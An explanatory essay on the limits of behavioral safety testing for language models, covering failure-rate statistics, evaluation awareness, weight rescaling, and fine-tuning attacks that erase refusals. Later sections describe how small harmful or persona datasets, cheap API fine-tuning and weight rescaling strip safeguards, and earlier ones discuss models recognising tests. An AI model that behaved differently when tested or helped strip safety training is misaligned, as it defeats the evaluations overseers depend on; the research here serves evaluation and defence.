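# Why Behavioral Tests Certify a Model's Current Outputs but Not a Model That Can Be Modified

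## What a behavioral test shows about a model

A behavioral test gives an AI model inputs and judges only its outputs. Developers of large language models rely on these tests when deciding whether to release a model. They send the model requests for dangerous help, count how often it complies, and publish the result. The result describes the model as tested, but many models are later modified. Developers train them further, engineers compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and outsiders who can obtain the files retrain them. Whether the result still holds for a modified model depends on what the test measured.

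A language model is a neural network, which combines an input with a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between the network's processing units. During training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its mistakes rarer. Once training stops, the weights determine how probable each output is for every possible input. This mapping is the function that the weights compute. Different weights can compute the same function. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 6 has different weights from one that multiplies by 3 and then by 4, but no test of outputs can distinguish them.

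Any change to the weights after a test is a modification. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a set of radiological images. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, so many slightly different values round to the same one. Developers may also continue training and save copies of the weights from time to time, called checkpoints.

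Who can make such changes depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, and users send text to the model through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the programming interface without giving them the weights. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example.

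### Inputs, a judge and a failure rate

In a behavioral test, testers choose a sample of inputs, collect the model's outputs, and have a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another model) mark each output as a pass or a failure. The share of failures estimates the failure rate of one fixed set of weights. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this rate also depends on how testers provoke failures, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

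The result of a behavioral test also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model. Out of 328 test prompts, four drew a response that the judge rated as more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were rated more harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is the rate that matters to users.

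The commonest result that developers would like to cite is a clean one, and here the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model passes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that the run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

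After about 300 trials with no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper limit after *n* clean trials is roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for any *n* above 30, as something to remember when a colleague reports a complication rate of zero. A claim like the testers', supported by stated evidence within stated limits, is a certificate.

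A behavioral test quickly becomes less likely to catch failures as they become rarer. Kaur calculates how many trials without a failure testers need to keep the chance of passing a bad model below 5%, and how often a bad model would pass a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench.

| True failure rate | Clean trials needed | Chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure |
|---|---|---|
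| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

A test that finds no harmful outputs is consistent with both a model that never fails and one that fails very rarely. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the exact confidence interval behind the 3/*n* shortcut to samples from language models, and when none of the samples is harmful, the lower bound on the failure rate is zero.

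The calculation assumes that the test results are independent of one another and that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. The first assumption often fails because test writers tend to produce prompts in families, from templates and paraphrases, and a model that handles one member of a family well probably handles the others well too. If 300 prompts come in families of ten and the correlation within a family is 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample by 1.9, to about 158 effective trials, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as only a first approximation. The second assumption matters because a model could fail on a kind of request that users send every day but the test almost never includes. A clean result would then put no limit on the failure rate users experience. Kaur compared two adversarial benchmarks with 9,089 queries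 from real users and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks.

A clean test is still useful evidence, and Kaur argues against critics who come close to calling it worthless. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold, which is stronger evidence than a single observed failure would give. Behavioral tests do what developers want when failures are frequent and the population of inputs is known.

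### Untested inputs and untested modifications

A behavioral test of one set of weights leaves doubt about the inputs that nobody tried. More and better prompts reduce that doubt, but they may not if the model treats a test differently from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for internal signs of this in six open-weight models. In every one, a simple linear classifier that read the model's internal activity could tell with some success whether the model registered its input as a test (the best scores were above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This does not prove that the models act on that information, but a model that did could pass any number of test-like prompts and still fail in use.

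Untested modifications raise a different uncertainty, about what the weights can become, and testing more prompts does not reduce it in the same way. Let θ be the weights, *f*(θ) the function they compute, and *U* a modification. A behavioral test constrains *f*(θ), but the modified model computes *f*(*U*(θ)), and *U* acts on the individual weights, which the test does not measure. Even knowing *f*(θ) on every possible input would determine *f*(*U*(θ)) only if *U* had the same effect on all weights that compute the same function. In general it does not, because the effects of training and rounding depend on how a function is spread over the weights.

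*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports experiments on two language models and three pairs of harmless traits. In one pair, the training targeted a fondness for owls and did not target the other trait, a preference for acacia trees. The researchers tested each model after a first round of fine-tuning, after a second round that taught the target trait, after both rounds in order, and after neither. They collected 100 responses for every combination and had other AI models judge them. The untargeted trait never appeared in the untouched models or after either round alone. After both rounds, it appeared in all six combinations of model and trait pair, in 25% to 93% of responses.

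Just before the second round, the untouched model and the model that had been through one round both scored zero on the acacia question. The same update then left the trait at zero in the untouched model but brought it out in the other. After 100 responses without the trait, a tester could have claimed a rate below about 3%. That claim would have been sound for the model tested but badly wrong for the same model after the second round.

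The researchers built the coupling on purpose, so the rates don't show how often ordinary updates have such effects. The two starting models also computed different functions, although they agreed on this question, and a wider test might have revealed a difference. The stronger claim, that two models can agree on every input and still respond differently to the same update, needs a separate argument.

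The acacia preference also shows how the doubts about hidden behavior and later modification are connected. A hidden behavior is one that a model has but does not show on the inputs a tester tries. It belongs to *f*(θ), so a lucky or patient tester could find it. A modification can expose it by changing which inputs trigger it. From the clean results alone, nobody can tell whether the model already had the preference and would have shown it on some untried prompt, or whether the weights only made the model ready to acquire it. The difference matters little to a person who relied on the test. Testers can also use this connection by changing the weights on purpose to look for hidden behavior. Training can also change how good the test is. In Olmo, a model family that Heidari and colleagues followed from checkpoint to checkpoint, the internal signs of test recognition were present early and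 grew stronger during supervised fine-tuning.

### One model or every model within reach

"This model is safe" can mean that *f*(θ) rarely fails on a stated population of inputs, or that *f*(*U*(θ)) rarely fails for every modification *U* that someone might make. The second claim must limit which modifications count, because unlimited training can turn any weights into any model of the same design. Those limits define the set of reachable models, which contains every model that can be made from given weights by stated kinds of modification within a stated limit, such as fine-tuning on at most a thousand examples. The set includes the original model.

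Three hundred clean trials cover only the version of the model that was tested. A tester could apply some modifications at random and test each result, but the statistics would then cover only modifications chosen the same way. They would not apply to someone who wants a harmful model and picks the modification that works.

A claim about a whole set of modified models is possible when the set is narrow enough. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) makes such a claim for SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model with quantized numbers in its final layer. It certifies how many of those numbers can change together while the model's text stays almost the same. The unmodified model continues each of 8,192 passages from a fixed collection by 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A passage counts against the certificate if any permitted combination of edits would change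 any of those tokens, and such passages must make up at most 1% of the whole collection. Because a single such combination is enough to count a passage against the certificate, the guarantee holds for all permitted combinations at once. However, it requires the rest of the network to stay fixed, covers passages from only one body of text, and concerns only agreement with the original model, whether or not the original was safe. It does not cover ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the network.

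### The case for testing alone

In one situation, the possibility of modification does not limit what a behavioral test shows. A developer trains a model, freezes the weights, tests them at the same precision it will use to serve them, and gives users access only through an interface that does not allow fine-tuning. Users can then reach only the tested model, so calling that model safe is the same as calling every reachable model safe. New instructions, a search tool or an attached database change the model's inputs but not its weights θ, so they raise only the question of untested inputs, which testers know how to work on. If the developer later updates the weights, it can test the new ones before any user has access to them.

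On this view, a certificate expires when the weights change, and the remedy is another test, which need not repeat the old one. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives the model the same varied prompts before and after a change, forms hypotheses from the differences between the answers, and checks them on held-out prompts. A developer with such a tool could have caught the acacia trees after the second round without having foreseen them. This is a serious argument, and for a closed model under tight control, retesting may be enough.

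The case for testing alone depends on demanding conditions, though. Bengio and colleagues describe continual fine-tuning after release as a usual way of keeping large models up to date, so a "frozen" model is often frozen only until its next update. If customers are allowed to fine-tune the model through the interface, each of them can produce a version that the original test did not cover. The weights could also be stolen. No theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but the same report cites research suggesting that AI data centers may not withstand the most capable attackers. With an open-weight model, the case for testing alone fails on the day of release, because nobody can recall the files and the developer cannot test, or even learn of, every version that others make. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*, point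 to analyses that found numerous open-weight models that users had fine-tuned specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards.

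## How two models with the same outputs can learn differently

Two models can give the same output for every possible input and still respond differently to the same training. A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, can show this. It computes *f*(*x*) = *a*·*b*·*x*, so its output depends only on the input and the product *ab*. One copy has the weights (1, 1) and another has (10, 0.1), so both return *x* for every *x*. We call the first copy balanced and the second lopsided.

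### One update to a two-weight model

Suppose we want to train both models to output 2 instead of 1 at *x* = 1. We can use ½(*ab* − 2)² as the loss, a number that shrinks as the output approaches the goal. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight (together, these slopes form the gradient) and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of each move is the size of the slope times the learning rate η, which is 0.01 for both models.

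The slope for *a* is (*ab* − 2)·*b* and the slope for *b* is (*ab* − 2)·*a*, so each weight moves in proportion to the other. In the lopsided model, the large *a* pushes *b* from 0.1 to 0.2, while *a* itself only moves from 10 to 10.001. The product is then 2.0002, and training is practically over after one update. In the balanced model, both weights move from 1 to 1.01 and the product only reaches 1.0201. It first comes within 1% of the target on update 114. (Treating training as a continuous process gives ln 99 / 4η, or about 115. Working through the updates one at a time gives 114.)

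Multiplying the two new weights together gives the general formula for one update:

new product = *ab* − η(*ab* − 2)(*a*² + *b*²) + η²(*ab* − 2)²*ab*.

The last term is negligible when η is small. Only *a*² + *b*² differs between the two models. It is 2 for the balanced model and 100.01 for the lopsided one. For weights (*c*, 1/*c*) it equals *c*² + 1/*c*², which is never below 2 and has no upper limit. A larger value does not always mean faster training, though. With *c* = 100, the first update would move the product from 1 to about 101, far past the target.

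The lopsided model's speed advantage depends on the learning rate of 0.01. At a rate of √2 − 1, or about 0.414, the balanced model also reaches 2 in a single update, so tuning the learning rate can remove the difference in speed. But the two kinds of model can also differ in what else changes while they learn, and tuning does not remove that difference.

### Which outputs move together

The two-weight formula is a special case of one that holds for any network. Let ∇*f*(*x*) be the list of slopes of the output at *x* with respect to each weight. When someone trains the model on examples *x*ᵢ with a loss ℓ, a small gradient step changes the weights by −η Σ ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) ∂ℓ/∂*f*(*x*ᵢ). To find the effect on the output at some input *x*, multiply this change by the slopes at *x*:

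change in *f*(*x*) ≈ −η Σ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) ∂ℓ/∂*f*(*x*ᵢ), where *K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*)·∇*f*(*x*′).

*K* measures how strongly training on one input moves the output for another. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) named it, and *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) derives the formula for a general loss. The factor ∂ℓ/∂*f*(*x*ᵢ) depends only on the model's outputs, so it is the same for any two models that compute the same function. *K* depends on the slopes of the output with respect to the weights, so it can differ between two such models. In the two-weight model, *K*(*x*, *x*′) = (*a*² + *b*²)*xx*′, which at *x* = *x*′ = 1 gives the 2 and 100.01 found above.

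*K* also determines how training on one input changes the outputs for others. Suppose a model with two inputs computes *f*(*x*) = *a*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂). A balanced version with *a* = 1, *w* = (1, 1) and a lopsided version with *a* = 10, *w* = (0.1, 0.1) both add their two inputs. Each is then trained only on the input (1, 0), until its output there is 2. In the balanced model, the output for the untrained input (0, 1) at first moves half as fast as the trained output, and it rises from 1 to about 1.41. In the lopsided model, it at first moves about a ten-thousandth as fast and stays at 1.00. Changing the learning rate η doesn't remove this difference, because η scales both movements equally. A tester who had checked the output for (0, 1) before training would find the result still accurate for the lopsided model but not for the balanced one.

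Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solved the training of such models exactly in *Get rich quick*, for the idealized case of infinitely small steps. They showed that if all weights share one learning rate, *a*² minus the sum of the squared *w* weights never changes during training. Training therefore doesn't balance a lopsided model. After training, the two-weight models again agree, with a product of about 2, but their weights are roughly (1.41, 1.41) and (10.001, 0.2), so the next task will again affect them differently.

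In networks with nonlinear units, the relative size of the layers' weights can also change what the network learns. Kunin and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on data generated by another network, the teacher. They made one layer's weights larger and the other's smaller, keeping the overall scale and the initial function the same. The hidden units aligned with the teacher's when the output weights were larger, but not when the input weights were larger.

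The weights matter less in extremely wide networks, though. *Neural Tangent Kernel* proves that as the layers of a randomly initialized network become infinitely wide, *K* approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on the random initial weights, and stays there throughout training. Two newly initialized networks of the same design would then respond to training in the same way. At any finite width, *K* depends on the weights and changes during training.

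### The limit on guarantees

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) derive a general limit from this dependence on the weights in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They consider open-weight models from which the developer has removed a harmful ability, and ask whether a measurement of the released model can guarantee a long recovery time (the number of training updates needed to restore the ability).

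Their argument starts from function-preserving rescaling, a change to the weights that leaves every output the same, such as multiplying *a* by 10 and dividing *b* by 10. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, allow it too. Their attention layers multiply the query and key matrices together, so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves the output unchanged. The proof that such a change still affects training takes four steps. The rescaling can be written as a matrix *A* that turns the weights θ into *A*θ.

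1. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so *L*(*A*θ) = *L*(θ) for every θ.
2. Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient at the rescaled weights is *A*⁻ᵀ∇*L*(θ), where *A*⁻ᵀ is the inverse of *A*, transposed. In the simplest case, making a weight ten times larger makes its slope ten times smaller.
3. One update therefore takes the rescaled model from *A*θ to *A*θ − η*A*⁻ᵀ∇*L*(θ).
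4. Undoing the rescaling gives θ − η*A*⁻¹*A*⁻ᵀ∇*L*(θ), which computes the same function as the updated rescaled model.

So training the rescaled model changes the outputs in the same way as training the original with a different step size in each direction. In the two-weight example, the lopsided model behaves like the balanced one trained with a step size of 0.0001 for *a* and 1 for *b*. Starting from (1, 1), one update with those step sizes gives (1.0001, 2), and the product is again 2.0002.

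Suppose a certificate uses some measurement of a model to guarantee that recovery will take at least *B* updates. If rescaling the model doesn't change the measurement, every rescaled version gets the same *B*. The guarantee must hold for the version that recovers fastest, so *B* cannot exceed that version's recovery time. This limit applies to every certificate based on behavioral tests, because rescaling doesn't change a model's outputs. In the two-weight example, at a learning rate of 0.01, such a certificate cannot guarantee that recovery will take more than one update, even though the balanced model needs 114.

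Rosati and colleagues mainly criticize a more ambitious measurement than a test score. Some researchers hope to make models resistant by removing the harmful information, and they measure success by mutual information, which expresses how much one quantity reveals about another. If a model's outputs have zero mutual information with the correct answers, no method can extract the answers from the outputs. Rescaling leaves this quantity unchanged too. A small example in the paper shows that a value of zero does not determine whether a model can learn the answers. The model is again *abx*, the input is −1 or 1, and the correct answer equals the input. With weights (0, 1) or (0, 0), the output is always 0 and reveals nothing. Yet from (0, 1), one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 leads to (1, 1), which is always right. From (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes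 the weights. No rescaling turns one of these models into the other, so models with equal outputs can differ even more than rescaling would make them differ.

Under the theorem, a certificate can still guarantee slow recovery if every rescaled version of the model recovers slowly. The four-step proof covers plain gradient descent, and other training methods need their own analysis. The result also depends on which weights an attacker trains, because rescaling weights that then stay frozen doesn't affect how the rest train.

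It also matters who can choose among versions with the same outputs. Anyone who holds the files can rescale the query and key matrices in a single pass, without data or training, and then fine-tune whichever version learns fastest. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an interface has to start from the version the developer stored. Developers can use the same freedom to slow training, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo a broad class of such changes with effort that grows only linearly with model size.

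### Equal function, different internal representation

Models with the same function can also differ in how they process an input. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this in two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix of weights, *W*₁, and the result by another, *W*₂. The result of the first multiplication is the network's internal representation of the input. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing the weights with *QW*₁ and *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ transforms the representation but leaves the output unchanged. Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the weights that solve a given task optimally and found that the representation can take almost any form. In one example, they chose weights that still gave the right answers but made the representations of a set of items, plotted together, form the shape of an elephant.

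Random noise can reveal the hidden difference between the networks, depending on where the researchers add it. When they added noise to the inputs, the expected loss rose in proportion to the summed squares of the entries in *W*₂*W*₁. This product is the network's function, so input noise raises the loss equally for two networks with the same function. When they added suitably scaled noise to the weights, the expected loss depended on the size of the internal representations plus the size of *W*₂, and both change with how the function is split between the layers. Only the solutions that minimize this sum are the most robust to weight noise, and the training data determine the similarities between their representations. Many other solutions have the same function but arbitrary representations.

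The same rule holds for the two-weight model. If *a* and *b* each receive an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the average squared error of the output at *x* = 1 is σ²(*a*² + *b*²) + σ⁴. With σ = 0.01, the balanced model's output is typically off by about 0.014 and the lopsided model's by about 0.1. The sum *a*² + *b*² also determines how strongly the output responds to a gradient step, so in this model the weights that respond most strongly to a gradient step are also the most sensitive to random errors.

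Braun and colleagues then checked whether the pattern holds in nonlinear networks. They trained eight networks of 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits and changed the weights in four ways that preserved the outputs on the training images. They rescaled units, added units with no outgoing connections, duplicated units while halving their outgoing weights, and altered the input weights in directions that the training images never use. Noise in the weights raised the test error of the networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units faster than that of the originals, although the error rose more slowly with duplicated units than with the other two changes because the noise partly averaged out. Noise in the inputs hurt only the networks whose input weights had been altered in the unused directions.

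This split matches the difference between untested inputs and untested modifications. Altering the unused directions changes the function on unfamiliar inputs, so a tester can detect the change by trying noisier images. The other three changes preserve the output for every input, so a tester can detect them only by changing the weights or looking inside the network.

Methods that inspect a model's internals can also become unreliable when its weights change. In the linear networks, Braun and colleagues trained a linear readout on the internal representation and then moved the weights through other solutions of the same task. The readout quickly lost accuracy while the network's answers stayed correct. A developer who monitors a model's internal activity would therefore need to recheck the monitor after the weights change, even if the outputs look the same.

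### The training method

Some training methods are unaffected by rescaling. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) designed one, Path-SGD, that divides each weight's update by a factor calculated from the other weights on the same paths through the network. In the two-weight model, it divides the update of *a* by *b*² and the update of *b* by *a*². The new product is then *ab*(1 − η(*ab* − 2)/*ab*)², which depends only on the old product, so balanced and lopsided models keep giving the same outputs throughout training.

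Many widely used methods fall between gradient descent and Path-SGD. Sign-based methods, for example, move every weight by the same amount, regardless of the size of the slope. The table compares the three approaches on the two-weight model, with η = 0.01 for all three.

| Training method | Updates until the product first reaches 1.98, from (1, 1) | The same, from (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 114 | 1 |
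| Equal-sized steps of 0.01 | 41 | 10 |
| Path-SGD | 194 | 194 |

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, analyzes the methods that developers use to train transformers. Adam, one of the most common, divides each update by a running average of the size of the slopes, so its first update moves both weights by about η, like the equal-sized steps in the table. After that update, the outputs of (1, 1) and (*c*, 1/*c*) at *x* = 1 still differ by η(*c* + 1/*c* − 2), or 0.081 for *c* = 10 and η = 0.01, compared with about 0.98 under gradient descent.

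Kim proves that gradient descent, AdamW (the usual variant of Adam) and the sign-based method Lion all fail to keep rescaled models equivalent if the models share a learning rate. For the models to stay equivalent, a weight that is ten times larger in one model must move ten times as far, but its gradient is ten times smaller. Standard methods respond to a smaller gradient with a step that is the same size or smaller.

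*Preconditioned Norms* (2025) shows that Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, is unaffected by any invertible linear change of the weights, a larger class than rescaling. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reviews several methods designed to be unaffected by rescaling, including one that performs gradient descent directly on products of weights along paths through the network. So a claim about how quickly a model can learn something needs to name the training method, the learning rate and the weights that will change. A method unaffected by rescaling may still be affected by other differences between models with the same function. The proof for Path-SGD covers the rescaling of single units but not, for example, the duplicated units that Braun and colleagues tested. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues leave open how far their argument extends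 to attacks unaffected by rescaling.

### How large the gap is in practice

Deliberate rescaling can greatly affect how real networks learn. Neyshabur and colleagues trained image classifiers with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each, after randomly rescaling some of the units. Two standard training methods then did so much worse that their error rates were often too high to fit on the graphs. Path-SGD produced identical curves with and without the rescaling.

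Kim rescaled a saved checkpoint of a transformer with 123.8 million weights and resumed training. The loss at the restart barely changed, but the model's final perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 3.78 points higher than that of a control. Rebalancing the matrices at intervals during training brought the final perplexity within 0.02 points of the control's.

The rescaled networks learned worse in both of these experiments, but rescaling can also make learning faster. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to classify news articles and then removed its ability to recognize two of the four topics. The model needed 280 updates to recover that ability. After they multiplied the query weights by 32 and divided the key weights by 32, which left the outputs unchanged, it needed 25. They let each version use the best of three learning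 rates, which partly answers the objection about tuning. But both versions did best at the highest rate they tried, so a wider search might have changed the gap, and the comparison rests on one run. In another test, the researchers taught the same 128 arbitrary word pairs to six rescaled versions of a 14-million-weight model, which needed between 865 and 1,825 updates. Rescaling also sped up relearning in a much larger model whose developers had filtered harmful material out of its training data.

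Ordinary training rarely produces weights as lopsided as these. Many developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. Among weights with the same product *ab*, *a*² + *b*² is smallest when *a* and *b* are equal in size, so weight decay pulls a lopsided model back toward balance. Kim found that rebalancing a transformer made almost no difference when nobody had unbalanced it first.

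*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) reports something similar for a different function-preserving change, which adds the same numbers to the final-layer weights of every class in an image classifier. In ten classifiers as ordinarily stored, the part of those weights that this change can alter freely made up only about 2% of their total squared size. In five other networks, weight decay steadily reduced that part. But converting the ten classifiers to a standard equivalent form nearly doubled the squared size of the final layer, which is used as a measure of robustness.

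Two models that pass the same test are rarely exact rescalings of each other. Usually they have been trained differently and compute different functions that happen to agree on the test prompts. The theory proves that a large gap is possible, but not how large the gap usually is. A person who holds the files and wants a harmful model can look for the worst case. For a developer planning a routine update, the typical effect matters more, and only experiments with real models and real modifications can measure it.

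## Fine-tuning after the test

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, and it absorbs what the text contains, including knowledge that could help someone do harm. The developer then fine-tunes the model on much less data to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. This stage, called alignment or safety training, mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in the weights. A test that counts refusals therefore measures the result of a fairly small adjustment, and another small adjustment can reverse it.

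### Why refusals are easy to undo

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions, before and after safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained model, began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The base model, which had only been pretrained, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had not been trained to refuse, but it had learned from ordinary text that a writer who opens this way rarely goes on to help.

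Safety training can therefore produce a good test score just by making a few opening words likely, and the researchers found signs that it does. The two models' predictions along harmful answers differed most over the first few tokens. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the share of harmful continuations from the safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%. Ordinary training data gives a model little practice at recovering from such an opening. People who write example responses don't start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through, and reinforcement learning scores only the responses that the model produces, which already begin with a refusal.

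The probability that a model writes a harmful answer is the probability of the answer's opening words times the probability of the rest given that opening. Safety training of this kind makes the first factor very small but hardly changes the second, so fine-tuning only has to restore the first. Gradient descent does that quickly. If the model gives the next token in a training example a probability of *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, and its slope with respect to the model's raw score for that token is −(1 − *p*). The slope's magnitude is 0.99 when *p* is 0.01 but 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, so fine-tuning most strongly raises the scores of the opening words that safety training made unlikely. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradient was largest at the first few positions. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates,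 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found the same loss of refusal openings in five models. Harmful fine-tuning cut the combined probability of 22 typical refusal openings from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. Developers can make safety training reach deeper into a response. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. But the models measured had not been fine-tuned afterwards, so it remains unclear whether the deeper effect would last.

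Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation, which they call elasticity. They argue that further fine-tuning tends to return a model to the behavior it learned in pretraining. They treat the model as a program that compresses its training data, because predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. Suppose a model is fitted to a very large pretraining dataset, an alignment dataset *k* times smaller, and a tiny third dataset. As the third grows, the model gets worse at compressing the other two, and their theorem shows that it gets worse at the alignment data roughly *k* times as fast as at the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. The theorem is an idealization, because it describes a model fitted to all three datasets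 together, while a person who fine-tunes a finished model normally uses only the new data. It also depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which the researchers name as its main theoretical weakness.

Their experiments are closer to what a tester would face. They trained copies of Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then fine-tuned each copy on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The copies with more safe training scored better at first, but they lost their safety faster and ended up scoring worse. A tester who ranked the copies by safety before the unsafe fine-tuning would have had the order backwards afterward. The initial drop was also steeper in models with more pretraining and in larger models (three sizes were compared, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights).

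Another of their experiments is less convincing. Training a model back toward an earlier checkpoint's answers gave a lower loss than training it forward in all 27 comparisons. But some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721), and the earlier checkpoint's answers may simply have been easier to predict. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea of reversion to individual training examples and argues that those furthest from the aligned model's own predictions contribute most to it.

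### The first results, from 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how little data it takes to compromise an aligned model's safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights they had, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received a 5.

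| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used each dataset's own system prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The researchers also wrote ten examples that contained no harmful content but trained the models to adopt an obedient persona. Fine-tuning on these raised the harmfulness rate from zero to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. None of the filters they tried flagged this data, so a provider that screens customers' uploads could have missed it.

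The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter most for ordinary users, who fine-tune a model to make it better at their own work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have undone some of the models' safety training, or that training for helpfulness makes a model less likely to refuse. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to Llama-2-7b-Chat's safety.

These results are for the models and safeguards of 2023. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI may have changed its checks since. Later experiments support the main finding but show that harmless fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two newer Llama models on four harmless datasets. The larger model answered harmful requests more often after training on each dataset. The smaller one answered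 13.9% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 32.6% after training on programming examples, and 8.8% after training on medical questions.

### Searching for the worst case

Testing a single fine-tuning recipe might miss a more damaging one, so *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) searched for the most damaging recipe. It tested 21 open-weight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to withstand tampering.

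The researchers tested each model against nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data in different ways, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one alters the model's internal activity as it runs, without changing the weights. An automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all. The researchers scored the responses from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which uses another language model to judge whether a response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. From each search, they kept the highest score among the trials in which the model lost at most 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The 10% is relative, so a model that starts at 45% has to stay at 40.5% or above.

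Every model ended with a worst-case score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging attack, which gave the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, was harmful fine-tuning that borrows from jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Its average score was 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82, so an attacker wouldn't need to pick the best method. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage. Across the two harmless methods, the worst scores for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35.

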